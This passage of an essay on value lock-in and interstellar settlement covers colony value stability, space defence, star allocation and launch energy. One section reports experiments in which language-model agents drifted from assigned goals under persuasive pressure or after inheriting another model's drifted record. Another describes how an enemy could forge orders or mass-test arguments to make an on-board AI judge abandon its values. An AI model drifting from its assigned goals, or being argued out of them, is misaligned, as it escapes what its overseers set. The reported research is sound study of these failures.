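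This would make the founders' moral mistakes permanent. It would also be hard to ban philosophy while allowing engineering, because new technology raises philosophical questions, such as whether a ban on killing also forbids pausing a mind. Stopping technology too early could leave the founders unable to escape Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that halting change would require a strong government over the whole civilization, work only until it met aliens, and risk a slow decline in which it kept its old values but lost influence. Even if a method of lock-in were feasible, it might not be worth using if it sacrificed most of what the founders hoped to achieve.

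Founders who allowed free inquiry might still end up with colonies that share one value system, though not necessarily the founders' own. Isolated colonies would converge if careful reflection leads minds to the same moral conclusions from very different starting points. Finnveden and colleagues accept that such convergence would defeat their claim that a wide variety of values can be made stable, at least for institutions that pursue philosophy seriously.

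Two colonies that met after a long separation would probably have developed different methods, even if both had kept their goals. Under the plan, both would carry an identical, perfectly preserved procedure for settling such differences. They might start fresh copies of the original judge, let each side present its case and accept the verdict. This should work for disagreements about how to run an economy or interpret a law. It would fail if either side had come to doubt the judge or the procedure, and colonies in causally separated regions could never use it.

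Finnveden and colleagues consider the preservation of information a solid part of their argument, but they are less certain that motives would stay stable. They guess that stability for trillions of years is more likely than not, and they think their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

### Experiments on whether AI agents keep their goals

Nobody has built an institution with all these safeguards, but researchers have tested whether ordinary AI agents keep an assigned goal over long runs. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, the model received news and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but never an order to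 switch. The researchers scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible).

When the instructions simply stated the goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. Bluntly reminding the model that the stated goal was its only one significantly reduced drift in every case.

In a harder test, models were told to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards reducing emissions, and then return to the original goal. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never drifted in what it bought in 240 such runs, but in the hardest ones it kept a few shares it should have sold. The longest temporary phases exceeded 90,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

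When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that models drift mainly because they imitate their own past behaviour rather than because the instructions are far back in the text. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

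Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. These showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure, but GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison, did drift. The researchers then gave each newer model the record of GPT-4o mini's 30 steps and had it take over. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a simulated hospital emergency room, most models recovered from the drift after the same kind of takeover.

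Similarly, a colony founded by settlers who had already drifted might inherit their habits along with their records. But the result also supports resetting systems, since the same models kept to the goal when they started with a clean record. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of long-running agents, describes another kind of failure in Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. If such breakdowns are independent, votes and resets should handle them well.

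A colony might also let its AIs revise their own instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their standing instructions in 54 runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred as stated values in all six models and survived more than 100 revisions in the longest run, although their wording kept changing. The experiment examined the text of the instructions, not whether the models followed them. Mathematical work has established that, under certain conditions, some idealized agents would preserve their goals when they modify themselves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it an open question how such requirements hold up when systems based on language models revise themselves many times.

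The drift in these experiments is very weak evidence that systems engineered for stability would also drift. The fund managers received their goals in a paragraph of instructions, chose between two simple aims, and had no judges, supervisors or resets. The newer models' steadiness over 30 steps is also very weak evidence that a system could keep its goals for a billion years. Menon and colleagues ran each model only ten times in the fund test, and even ten perfect runs would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of one run in four.

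### Changing a colony's values after launch

Even with a perfect copying system, values would not be fixed at launch, because people at home could still send new orders that overtake the probe.

The distance budget shows how long they would have. The figures here are newly calculated from it, using Olson's cosmological values. Suppose a probe travels at 0.8 of light speed to a galaxy at a comoving distance of 10 billion light-years today. The probe uses 10/0.8, or 12.5 billion light-years, of the 16.6 billion in the budget, whereas a signal uses only 10 billion. Light leaving at launch would take about 2.7 billion years to cover the difference of 2.5 billion light-years, because space keeps expanding. Orders sent up to 2.7 billion years after launch therefore arrive no later than the probe, which lands about 24 billion years after launch.

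Later orders would arrive after the colony was founded. To reach it, they would have to leave within about 8.6 billion years of launch. By then, light sent at launch would have covered 6.6 billion of the 16.6 billion light-years it can ever cross, leaving the 10 billion between the signal and the colony. The colony could never report back, because at this probe speed only colonies within about 7.4 billion light-years can signal home.

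Faster probes leave less time to send orders after them. At 99.9 per cent of light speed, orders for the same galaxy would have to leave within about 10 million years of the probe's launch to arrive by the time it does. Within the Milky Way, a probe travelling 50,000 light-years at 80 per cent of light speed would take 62,500 years, so orders could follow for 12,500 years, which is still more than twice the length of recorded history.

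Launch therefore fixes a colony's values only if the builders give it no way to amend them, or if it ignores whoever later tries to. Shulman's one-line instruction to obey orders sent later leaves the colony's values to whoever controls the transmitter at home, so a revolution on Earth a million years after launch could still redirect probes in flight. Founders would want a way to send corrections if they doubted their own conclusions, but would want probes to ignore later orders if they distrusted their successors.

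One compromise would let the home civilization send evidence and arguments but leave the decision to the copy of the original judge on board. Home could tell the colony about a moral mistake but could not order it to abandon its principles. This would lock in a procedure for changing values, but the values could still change if the judge found the arguments convincing.

An enemy could hijack a colony that obeys signals by forging an order, and a colony that could not get a reply from home would have no way to confirm it. Today's digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but someone might learn to during a journey of billions of years. Secret codes that each authenticate only one message would avoid this weakness, but home would have to keep its copies safe for as long as it wanted to send amendments. Even a genuine code would not prove that the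 sender shared the founders' values.

Probes that refused all orders and accepted only arguments would still be vulnerable, because an enemy could capture one and study its judge. The enemy could run millions of copies of the judge, try a different argument on each, and find an argument that made it abandon its values. If every colony had the same judge, the enemy could then broadcast that argument to all of them.

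## The view that the first settlers divide space for good

A civilization can put the same judge in every colony only if one power launches all the probes. If several powers launch their own in different directions, no single value system will reach everywhere. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that this permanent loss of global coordination is itself a lock-in event. But it doesn't determine which power gets which region, because one wave of colonization might still overrun another, and borders might shift for as long as neighbours could reach each other.

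MacAskill's essay for Forethought gives a reason to think the borders would hardly shift either. On this view, the speed of light stops any one value system from winning everywhere but also protects each from the others, so an early division of space becomes permanent.

### From castles to star systems

MacAskill begins with war on Earth, where castles and trenches each gave defenders the advantage until attackers found new weapons. But the number of possible weapons may be limited. A civilization that has reached technological maturity, meaning it has made essentially every possible discovery, will never be surprised by a new one. If defenders have the advantage at that stage, and kept it while the civilization was getting there, even a weak owner can hold its territory indefinitely.

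Each group might keep whatever star systems it settled first. Owners could live indefinitely, and those who died could leave their stars to heirs they chose. Owners could also sell stars or give them away, but those who started with little would have little to trade, so the final division of stars would depend heavily on the first.

Settlers can divide space permanently without intending to. Building an AGI to enforce a constitution is a deliberate attempt to control the future, but a group that settles a star and declines to leave has already determined who holds that star. MacAskill therefore thinks that path dependence in space happens by default, provided that star systems are defence-dominant, which the essay treats as plausible rather than established. He leaves open whether a permanent balance of power would be good. Nobody could impose a tyranny on everyone, but a group that tortured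 its own subjects would be as safe from its neighbours as any other.

### Three ways to hand out the stars

The essay mentions three ways in which groups might first acquire star systems: whoever arrives first keeps them, the highest bidder buys them, or everyone follows an agreed principle. To see how much the choice matters, suppose that a company, a republic and a church are about to settle the Milky Way's 100 billion stars. The company has 60 per cent of the solar system's industry and 10 per cent of its people, the republic has 30 per cent of each, and the church has 10 per cent of the industry and 60 per cent of the people. Their probes are equally fast and fly straight from the Sun to their targets. Together they can launch 100 million probes a day, with each group's share proportional to its industry, and no group sends a probe to a star that a rival's probe will reach first.

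If all three start on the same day, they claim the last star after 1,000 days, and each gets a share in proportion to its industry. If the company starts 500 days before the others, it claims 30 billion stars before they begin and then 42 billion of the remaining 70 billion. A five-year lead would give the company every star, but would give the church, which launches only 10 million probes a day, about 26 per cent.

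With more industrial capacity, the company would need a much shorter lead. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small, very fast craft to every star in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. If the company could harness most of that output and had its probes ready, a one-day lead might be enough to claim everything.

An auction in which everyone bids all they have also gives 60, 30 and 10 per cent. But if the republic's voters were willing to spend only a third of their wealth on distant stars, the company would get 75 per cent and the others 12.5 per cent each. The result also depends on who receives the money. Suppose the auctioneer sells half the stars, divides the proceeds equally among all people, and then sells the other half. The church's members now hold 60 per cent of the cash, so the church buys most of the second half and ends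 up with the same total share as the company.

An agreement to share the stars by population favours the church even more. It also gives every group a reason to inflate its numbers. If digital people count, the company could double the total population by running copies of its staff before the census, which would raise its share from 10 to 55 per cent.

| Rule | Company | Republic | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
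| First arrival, same start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| First arrival, company 500 days ahead | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| First arrival, company five years ahead | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Single auction, everyone bids everything | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Two auctions, first proceeds shared per head | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Agreed shares by population | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| The same, after the company copies its staff | 55% | 15% | 30% |

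The company has little reason to accept 10 per cent if it can launch early and take everything. For it to accept, the others would need some way to stop the launch, or the company would have to care about fairness. MacAskill adds that even a principled procedure could be a mistake. Under defence dominance, nobody could correct the mistake later without the consent of those who had gained from it.

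### Attacking another galaxy

Very few people have studied whether settled space would be easy to defend. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge works through one case, in which a civilization that fills Andromeda attacks one that fills the Milky Way, 2.5 million light-years away. Both are technologically mature and about equally strong, and neither can break the known laws of physics. Millidge, who is not a physicist, concludes that the attacker would need far more mass and energy than the defender and would be extremely unlikely to wipe out a prepared defender.

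Lasers are the best weapon for a surprise attack because no warning can arrive before the beam. Rob Wiblin, in a talk on the essay for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, puts the combined power of one galaxy's lasers at 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But attackers in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could predict a star's position over those five million years, but not that of a habitat that keeps changing course at random. A prudent defender would therefore take its stars apart for fuel and spread out into billions of small moving habitats. Millidge says attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

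A projectile moving at nearly the speed of light can steer towards its target, but light from the launch arrives before it does. If the distance is L light-years and the speed is a fraction v of light speed, the warning in years is

L × (1/v − 1).

A projectile from Andromeda travelling at 0.9 of light speed gives the defender up to 280,000 years of warning. A slight sideways push from a laser can make it miss, so the defender doesn't have to destroy it.

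An unsigned physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that this push would take a lot of energy. By its figures, moving a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres off course in 4,000 seconds takes about 10²⁰ joules. But accelerating the projectile to 0.9 of light speed takes more than 10²⁶ joules, so the defender still needs only about a millionth of the attacker's energy. The 4,000 seconds overstate the defender's warning time. The projectile takes that long to cross the last light-hour, but a defender watching from the target would see it enter that stretch only 400 seconds before impact. Even if the late warning made deflection take a hundred times more energy, defence would still need far less than attack.

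An invasion fleet has to brake at its destination, as the first settlers do, but defenders can shoot at it while it slows down. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge explains that the fleet cannot count on machinery at the destination to slow it down, so it has to carry its braking fuel and spend energy launching that too. A ship that brakes from half the speed of light, with exhaust at a tenth of light speed, must set out with 243 times the mass that arrives. From 0.9 of light speed, the factor is about 2.5 million. According to the physics review, a magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas in space without fuel, but it would give off visible radiation.

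According to Wiblin, the attacker's best hope is to slip self-replicating probes into the defender's galaxy and build weapons there. The defender would have its entire industry nearby to hunt down the probes, but it would have to find nearly all of them.

Millidge infers that conquest would usually use more resources than it could gain. Wiblin adds that even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy than by attacking another. If so, the wars between colonies that Torres fears would seldom benefit the attacker, and whoever reached a galaxy first would probably keep it. Millidge allows that an attacker might still hate the defender enough to ignore the losses, or might strike a young civilization before it had spread out.

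### Attacking the star next door

The enormous distance in the Andromeda example helps the defender. But MacAskill's argument is about star systems, and neighbouring ones in the same galaxy may be only a few light-years apart.

Lasers show the difference most clearly. A beam spreads as it travels, producing a spot with a radius of about 1.22 × λL/D, where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror. The physics review uses this formula to dispute Millidge's claim that lasers could hit targets a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy. Hitting such a target with infrared light at a wavelength of one micrometre would require an array of mirrors about as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The review gives a width at least a hundred times greater, which its own formula does not support. The table applies the formulas to both distances.

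| | Stars 10 light-years apart | Andromeda and the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a projectile at 0.9 of light speed | 1.1 years | 280,000 years |
| Warning at 0.99 of light speed | 37 days | 25,000 years |
| Age of the gunners' information when a laser beam lands | 20 years | 5 million years |
| Radius of the spot from a mirror 1,000 km wide | 115 km | 29 million km |

An attacker at a neighbouring star could easily hit a planet or any other large structure in a predictable orbit, but small moving habitats would be hard to hit. A habitat that unpredictably changed its speed by a metre per second could be about 600,000 kilometres from its expected position after 20 years, more than 5,000 times the radius of the beam. An attacker might therefore destroy most of what its neighbour had built without eliminating the neighbour. To take the star, it would have to send ships that could slow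 down among the survivors and defeat them.

So the case for defence dominance is weaker between stars than between galaxies. Between stars, it depends much more on how the defenders live. Defenders who wanted forests and cities on a planet would be much easier to destroy than those willing to live in scattered machines.

### How large the defender's advantage must be

Millidge's argument assumes that the two sides are equal, so it leaves out the unequal neighbours that a first division of space would probably create. The physics review is wrong to call the argument circular for this reason.

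Suppose the company started 500 days early, so that the company, the republic and the church hold 72, 21 and 7 per cent of the stars, and that an attacker needs 3.5 times the defender's resources to win. The company has only 3.4 times as much as the republic, so it can't win there at first, but it has ten times as much as the church. If it takes the church's stars without heavy losses, it will have nearly 3.8 times as much as the republic and can then take the republic too. The republic and the church would be safe if they fought together, since the company has only 2.6 times their combined resources, but help from an ally across the galaxy could take 100,000 years to arrive. Every border would hold without allies only if an attacker needed more than about ten times the defender's resources. This calculation assumes that each power can gather its forces in one place. In a real galaxy, each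 border would depend on the balance of forces nearby.

New colonies also need time to build their defences. If a colony's industry doubled every year, settlers who landed ten years before a rival would have about a thousand times the rival's industry when it arrived. Settlers who landed only two weeks earlier would have hardly any advantage, and the two groups might fight. Arriving first therefore produces clear borders only where one group lands well before the other.

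Defence dominance also protects rebels, because a star system that can hold off a much stronger enemy can hold off the power that founded it. The company might own 60 billion stars when its probes land, but it couldn't retake by force any that later broke away. The three large shares would stay intact only if the colonies within each remained loyal, which depends on whether founders can make their colonies' values last. Otherwise defence dominance might keep billions of small owners independent, and the first allocation would fix little beyond where each one began.

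### Weapons that win no territory

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone expects attackers to have the advantage in space, but admits that most people Stone has discussed this with disagree. Nuclear weapons could destroy any country within an hour, even though countries take a very long time to build. Stone thinks destructive power will overcome every defence at the limits of technology. A self-replicating probe could study a star system's defences and redesign itself to beat them. But the defender could also redesign its defences, using the output of a whole star, and Stone does not show why the probe would stay ahead.

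The two sides also disagree about timing. Millidge thinks that young civilizations are vulnerable and mature ones nearly indestructible. Stone suspects that star systems might be easy to defend at first but very hard to defend once their inhabitants can use the full energy of a star. If Stone is right, the first division of space could look stable for centuries and then collapse.

Some of the dangers on Stone's list do not require conquest. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Stone gives it a 50 per cent chance of being possible and is certain that it would end a galactic civilization. Another is strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone gives it a 20 per cent chance of being real and, if it is, an 80 per cent chance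 of being able to destroy a galactic civilization. Stone considers self-replicating machines certainly possible and gives them a 75 per cent chance of being able to destroy such a civilization. Stone says all of these figures are guesses.

Stone's main argument is that even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty when enough independent actors run it for long enough. If each of N star systems has a probability p per year of starting such a disaster, the probability that at least one does so within t years is

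1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

With 100 million systems and a one-in-a-trillion chance per system per year, the probability of at least one occurrence is 63 per cent after 10,000 years and above 99.99 per cent after 100,000. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, the civilization would need to reduce the yearly chance per system to about one in a billion billion.

This arithmetic assumes that p stays constant and that the systems act independently, but neither has to be true under divided lock-in. If three powers each kept firm control of their colonies and none wanted to destroy everything, the risk would depend on only three decisions, plus accidents and disloyal colonies. Stone's calculation would apply in full if 100 million independent systems shared the galaxy behind secure borders, because nobody could inspect a neighbour or stop its experiments.

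A reader replied that humanity would almost certainly build a superintelligence before it spread to other stars, and that this superintelligence would control all settled matter and prevent such disasters. The reader added that backups in many places would let it restore whatever a local attack destroyed. Stone answered that the first ships might leave before any superintelligence existed, and that backups would not help because nearly all the dangers listed either spread by themselves or have unlimited range. Stone concedes, however, that later and faster ships could probably catch up with the first settlers and offer them a place in a common system of government.

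The expansion of space can put some settlers beyond the reach of a disaster that starts at home. Light leaving home today could eventually cross 16.5 billion light-years, but light leaving 12 billion years from now could cross only about 8.5 billion. If settlers left today at 0.9 of light speed, they would eventually reach 14.9 billion light-years from home. If somebody at home triggered vacuum decay 12 billion years later, it would destroy about 19 per cent of the volume they settle. If it had started on the day they left, it would eventually have caught all of them. Hostile probes sent after the same delay, and no faster than the settlers' ships, could reach only about 14 per cent of that volume. Expansion gives no such protection within a single galaxy, and in the example a colony far from home could also start a disaster of its own.

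Nobody could gain territory by triggering vacuum decay, so it doesn't show that territory is easy to conquer. But an owner who could trigger it might use the threat to demand territory from a larger neighbour. The threat would be most believable from an owner who would rather have an empty universe than one run by others. Stone thinks the most likely motive for carrying it out is to end suffering on an astronomical scale. Defence dominance could strengthen this motive, because neighbours who could not rescue a tyrant's victims might see destruction as the only way to help them.

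### Secure owners who change their minds

Even if borders were permanent, the values within them could change. Suppose the company, the republic and the church hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the stars, and after 40,000 years the republic's citizens convert to the church's creed. The share of stars where that creed is held would rise from 10 to 40 per cent without any border moving.

Divided lock-in needs both secure borders and owners whose values last. Secure borders stop conquerors from imposing new values, but they also make it safer for owners to change their own. A country on Earth that loses interest in its army may be conquered, whereas an owner with reliable automatic defences could turn to pacifism, mysticism or idleness and keep all its territory. MacAskill notes that even a dictator of the whole world might later give up power or reflect at length on what to value, but thinks extensive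 reflection less likely because a dictator never has to face an opposing argument. People might also use technology to make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to be so certain of the faith that no evidence would ever count against it.

Even if no fleet could cross a border, persuasion could still change values on the other side. An owner could prevent this by refusing to listen, but it would then also miss useful discoveries and warnings. Owners who wanted to find out what was right would have reason to listen, and they might converge on one value system while keeping separate governments.

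Trade could change the borders. Suppose the church wants the two billion stars nearest the Earth, and its rivals hold them and will trade each one for five distant stars. If the church got 10 per cent of the galaxy in the first division, it could trade its 10 billion stars for all of them. If it got 7 per cent, it could get 1.4 billion. If the company launched five years early, the church would have no stars to trade.

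Defence dominance makes such bargains hard to enforce. If the company accepted the church's distant stars and then refused to leave the near ones, the church couldn't drive it out. A treaty enforced by AGI could help. In MacAskill's version, each side would build its police and military AIs to obey the treaty, and would let the other side confirm this by examining how those AIs work. Inspection would be much easier while everyone was still in the same solar system. Later, inspectors would have to travel between stars, and the AIs might have changed by the time their report got home.

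Owners who could verify each other's machines might go further and merge, replacing their separate AIs with ones that served a compromise between their values, weighted by what each side contributed. If every owner joined, the outcome would be universal lock-in, but the first allocation would still have influenced the weights. Owners in different galaxies would have to complete any merger, trade or conversion before they became causally separated.

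A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, asked whether immortal rivals with conflicting values would fight until natural selection determined which of them survived. If nobody can take a star from its owner, natural selection has little effect once every star is occupied. But the reader also expected some owners to want successors unlike themselves, perhaps with different values. An owner who gave such successors their own stars could not take those stars back by force.

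## Whether one power controls Earth before the first ships leave

One value system can reach everywhere only if a single power launches every ship, so it matters a great deal whether anyone already rules Earth when the first ships leave. The timing matters most to people who think probes can carry fixed values, and least to those who think distance will change the colonies anyway.

| Order of events | If distance makes values diverge | If competition decides | If probes carry fixed values | If first settlers keep what they reach |
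|---|---|---|---|---|
| One power rules Earth, then launches every ship | One set of values at first, many later | Little to select among until some colony changes | Universal lock-in | One owner, minus any colonies that break away |
| Several powers launch at about the same time | Many values, and more over time | The fastest settlers' values lead the front | Several fixed value systems | Lasting borders, with shares set by the launches |
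| A few ships leave, then one power takes Earth and launches the rest | Many values | The faster side's values lead the front | At least two fixed value systems | The early ships keep whatever they reach first |
| One power rules Earth and lets nobody leave | Too little distance for much divergence | No race | The ruler's values, around one star | Nothing to divide |

In the third case, later ships could overtake the first ones. Suppose dissidents leave at 10 per cent of light speed, and 30 years later the new rulers of Earth send ships at 99 per cent of light speed. The rulers' ships overtake them 3.3 light-years out, before the nearest star. If the dissidents travel at half the speed of light, they stay ahead for about 30 light-years, a region with a few hundred stars. Universal lock-in would then fail in the strict sense, but the rulers could still take almost all of the galaxy unless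 the dissidents' colonies quickly launched fast ships of their own.

### How much energy a launch would take

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilization could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to show that aliens could have come here from millions of other galaxies, which makes their apparent absence more puzzling. So they asked what known physics allows, and assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task.

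The plan starts on Mercury. Machines set up a square kilometre of solar panels, use the power to mine the planet, and throw the material into space. There, other machines turn it into solar collectors that orbit the Sun, forming a Dyson swarm. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors are one-third efficient, that a tenth of the power goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process and place in orbit. On these assumptions, the machines finish taking Mercury apart in 31 years, and most of the material leaves in the last four.

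The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns or lasers that launch the probes, so the probes need fuel only for braking. Each probe's payload is a 30-gram replicator with an AI and manipulator arms. For comparison, an acorn can weigh one gram, and it builds a tree that makes more acorns. As an upper limit, Armstrong and Sandberg use a 500-tonne replicator from a cautious 1980 design. Each replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, builds another Dyson swarm and sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy. Every colony is then only two or three launches from home. Armstrong and Sandberg think this makes it more plausible that one civilization could keep the same motives everywhere.

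| Braking method | Mass of each probe | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies targeted | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy | The same with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
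| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The times assume that the swarm surrounds the Sun and does nothing else, and that after losses only a sixth of the Sun's output ends up in the probes. The last design relies on the expansion of space, or a device such as a magnetic sail, to slow the probe down.

MacAskill's figure in the Forethought essay, minutes or hours of the Sun's output, fits this range. The essay lists *Eternity in six hours* among its sources, so the figure is hardly independent support. MacAskill includes every star system in the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg leave those to a second wave, which they expect to take about as long to launch.

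Six hours refers to the energy needed, equal to the Sun's output over that time, and gives little indication of how long the launches would take. To launch the fusion probes in six hours, the guns would have to fire about 70,000 of them every second. Even at a million times the acceleration of Earth's gravity, a probe would need a track 6 million kilometres long, about 16 times the distance to the Moon, to reach 80 per cent of light speed. Lasers would not need a track, and spreading the launches over ten years would not increase the energy required.

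Armstrong and Sandberg think their most vulnerable assumptions are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. If the fission rocket were half as efficient as they assume, the craft needed to bring a 30-gram payload to a stop would grow from 31 tonnes to about 9,600, and the energy required would grow from half an hour of sunlight to about six days' worth. The increase would hardly matter to a civilization with a Dyson swarm.

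Dust could matter much more. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = exp(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the density of grains large enough to destroy it. For the most distant galaxies this gives about 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, it gives about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg say that even leaving the Local Group would then become problematic, but their formula gives fewer than 20 probes for a galaxy a billion light-years away. More dust would shrink the reachable region without closing it off.

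There is also more dust inside a galaxy than between galaxies, so launching straight from the Sun may not work. They propose building staging points a few thousand parsecs (roughly 10,000 light-years) outside the Milky Way. This adds little time on a cosmic scale, as they say, but it would put the main launch more than 10,000 years after the first ships left the Sun, and the staging colonies would have to stay loyal until then.

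### How soon ships could leave after advanced AI

The 31 years for Mercury don't include the time needed to develop the machines, and Armstrong and Sandberg expected AI and self-replicators within the next few millennia. MacAskill once expected people to stay on Earth for a long time, but now thinks widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to improve itself rapidly. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a forum essay, suggests that if AI produces a century of growth in a decade, space development within two decades is plausible.

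Such estimates depend on how fast industry can grow, which is easier to study than starships. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables that record what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, output would double about once a year, even without new technology. Growth would start more slowly because robots and the machine tools that make them are scarce. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

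The world now uses about 20 trillion watts. If that doubled every year, it would match the Sun's output in about 44 years. But a power that spread the half-hour fission launch over a year would need only about 28 doublings. Nearly all of this growth would have to happen in space, because the energy needed would far exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth. We can infer little about factories there from tables of American industry.

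In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone expects a full Dyson swarm to take 20 to 60 years to build, but calls this range a subjective opinion. One commenter replied that, setting aside limits such as waste heat, a million-tonne colony could grow enough to take Mercury apart in about four years if industry in space doubled every month. Another compared today's space industry, with its separate and poorly funded projects, to a medieval blacksmith trying to build a modern battery factory. That comparison was about today's industry, not one run by advanced AI.

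The present pace supports the slower estimates. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of one precision part limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, although that is 30 times current output and the limit should rise. Binder argues that such problems and slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by years but not stop it. If a few tasks could not be automated, workers freed from all the others could do them.

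*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) is much more pessimistic. It argues that a fully independent self-replicating factory is beyond current technology, and that perhaps only a civilization that already had a Dyson sphere could build one. If so, people would have to guide the factories that build the swarm, and the 31-year schedule would fail at its first step. But the paper does not consider AI that can do all human work, which would remove the need for human guides.

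The first ship could leave long before anyone was ready to settle the universe. Launching one 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light would take about a year and a half of the world's present energy use, by the figures in *Eternity in six hours*. A group that only wanted to reach the nearest star would need far less. Launching a 100-kilogram craft at a tenth of light speed would take about as much electricity as a large power station produces in three years. With the same fission rocket for braking, the craft could deliver about 8 kilograms after a journey of about 43 years. If a replicator that small were possible, a wealthy company could launch one, so a power that wanted to control every departure would have to be in charge before companies could do this.

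One country is more likely to control Earth before the first ships leave if power concentrates quickly. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A leading country might therefore dominate Earth within a few years, while a Dyson swarm would probably take decades to build. If no country pulled ahead, several could probably launch at about the same time.

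### Stopping others from leaving

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, unauthorized departures would probably stop threatening a world-ruling institution once it had sent out its own settlers and controlled all the accessible resources in space. The institution could therefore either prevent such departures or take control of those resources first.

Preventing unauthorized launches seems feasible at first. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with loyal AI would have the resources to assign an AI to watch each person, though the paper expects that much less surveillance would be enough. Fast launches would also be easy to notice, since the 100-kilogram craft would carry as much energy as 11 million tonnes of TNT. Slow launches would be easier to hide, but a craft as slow as Voyager 1 would take more than 70,000 years to reach the nearest star, so the institution could send a garrison to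 get there first.

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that fugitives might leave so fast, and in such an unexpected direction, that nobody could catch them. Speed alone would not be enough, because pursuers travelling at almost the speed of light would take only about a century to catch a craft that had left a year earlier at 99 per cent of light speed. The fugitives would also have to hide their direction, or leave in such numbers that the pursuers could not follow them all.

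A power might control departures without ruling Earth. Stone thinks the first power to build even a primitive Dyson swarm could stop everyone else from leaving, for instance by blocking the laser that pushes a rival's ship. In Stone's model, a rival who started four years later would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up. A commenter replied that rivals with the same technology would not wait even one year.

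One power's control of Earth might start with a lead in rocket launches. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or attacks on launch sites. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them.

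### A government that lets nobody go

Hanson thinks a world government would be more likely to prevent interstellar settlement than to lead it. *Our Likely Future Filter* is about the "great filter", Hanson's term for everything that stops dead matter from becoming a civilization visible from far away. The universe looks dead, so the filter must be enormous, and Hanson's best guess is that a substantial part of it is still ahead of us.

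The argument starts from two long trends: the world's cultures are merging, and governments are becoming larger, more capable and more centralized. Hanson expects both to continue, even if civilization falls and recovers or human-level AI comes to dominate society. They lead towards a fairly totalitarian world government that is good at repressing dissent. Hanson sees four possible end points:

1. Relatively free expeditions settle other stars, and the galaxy becomes varied enough for healthy cultural evolution to restart. Earth may later have to fight the settlers' strange and powerful descendants.
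2. A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilization arises in the half billion years for which Earth can still support advanced life.
3. Expeditions leave, but Earth's government constrains them so heavily and permanently that they can neither contest Earth nor produce a varied galaxy.
4. An entrenched, effectively immortal world government keeps everyone at home. Once innovation has run out, it only has to maintain its abilities and its control of Earth.

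The last three make up the future part of the filter, and Hanson thinks the fourth contributes most to it. The post gives no probability. An earlier post, *Two Types of Future Filters*, called such a ban "not a terribly likely scenario", but concluded that too much coordination was about as worrying as too little.

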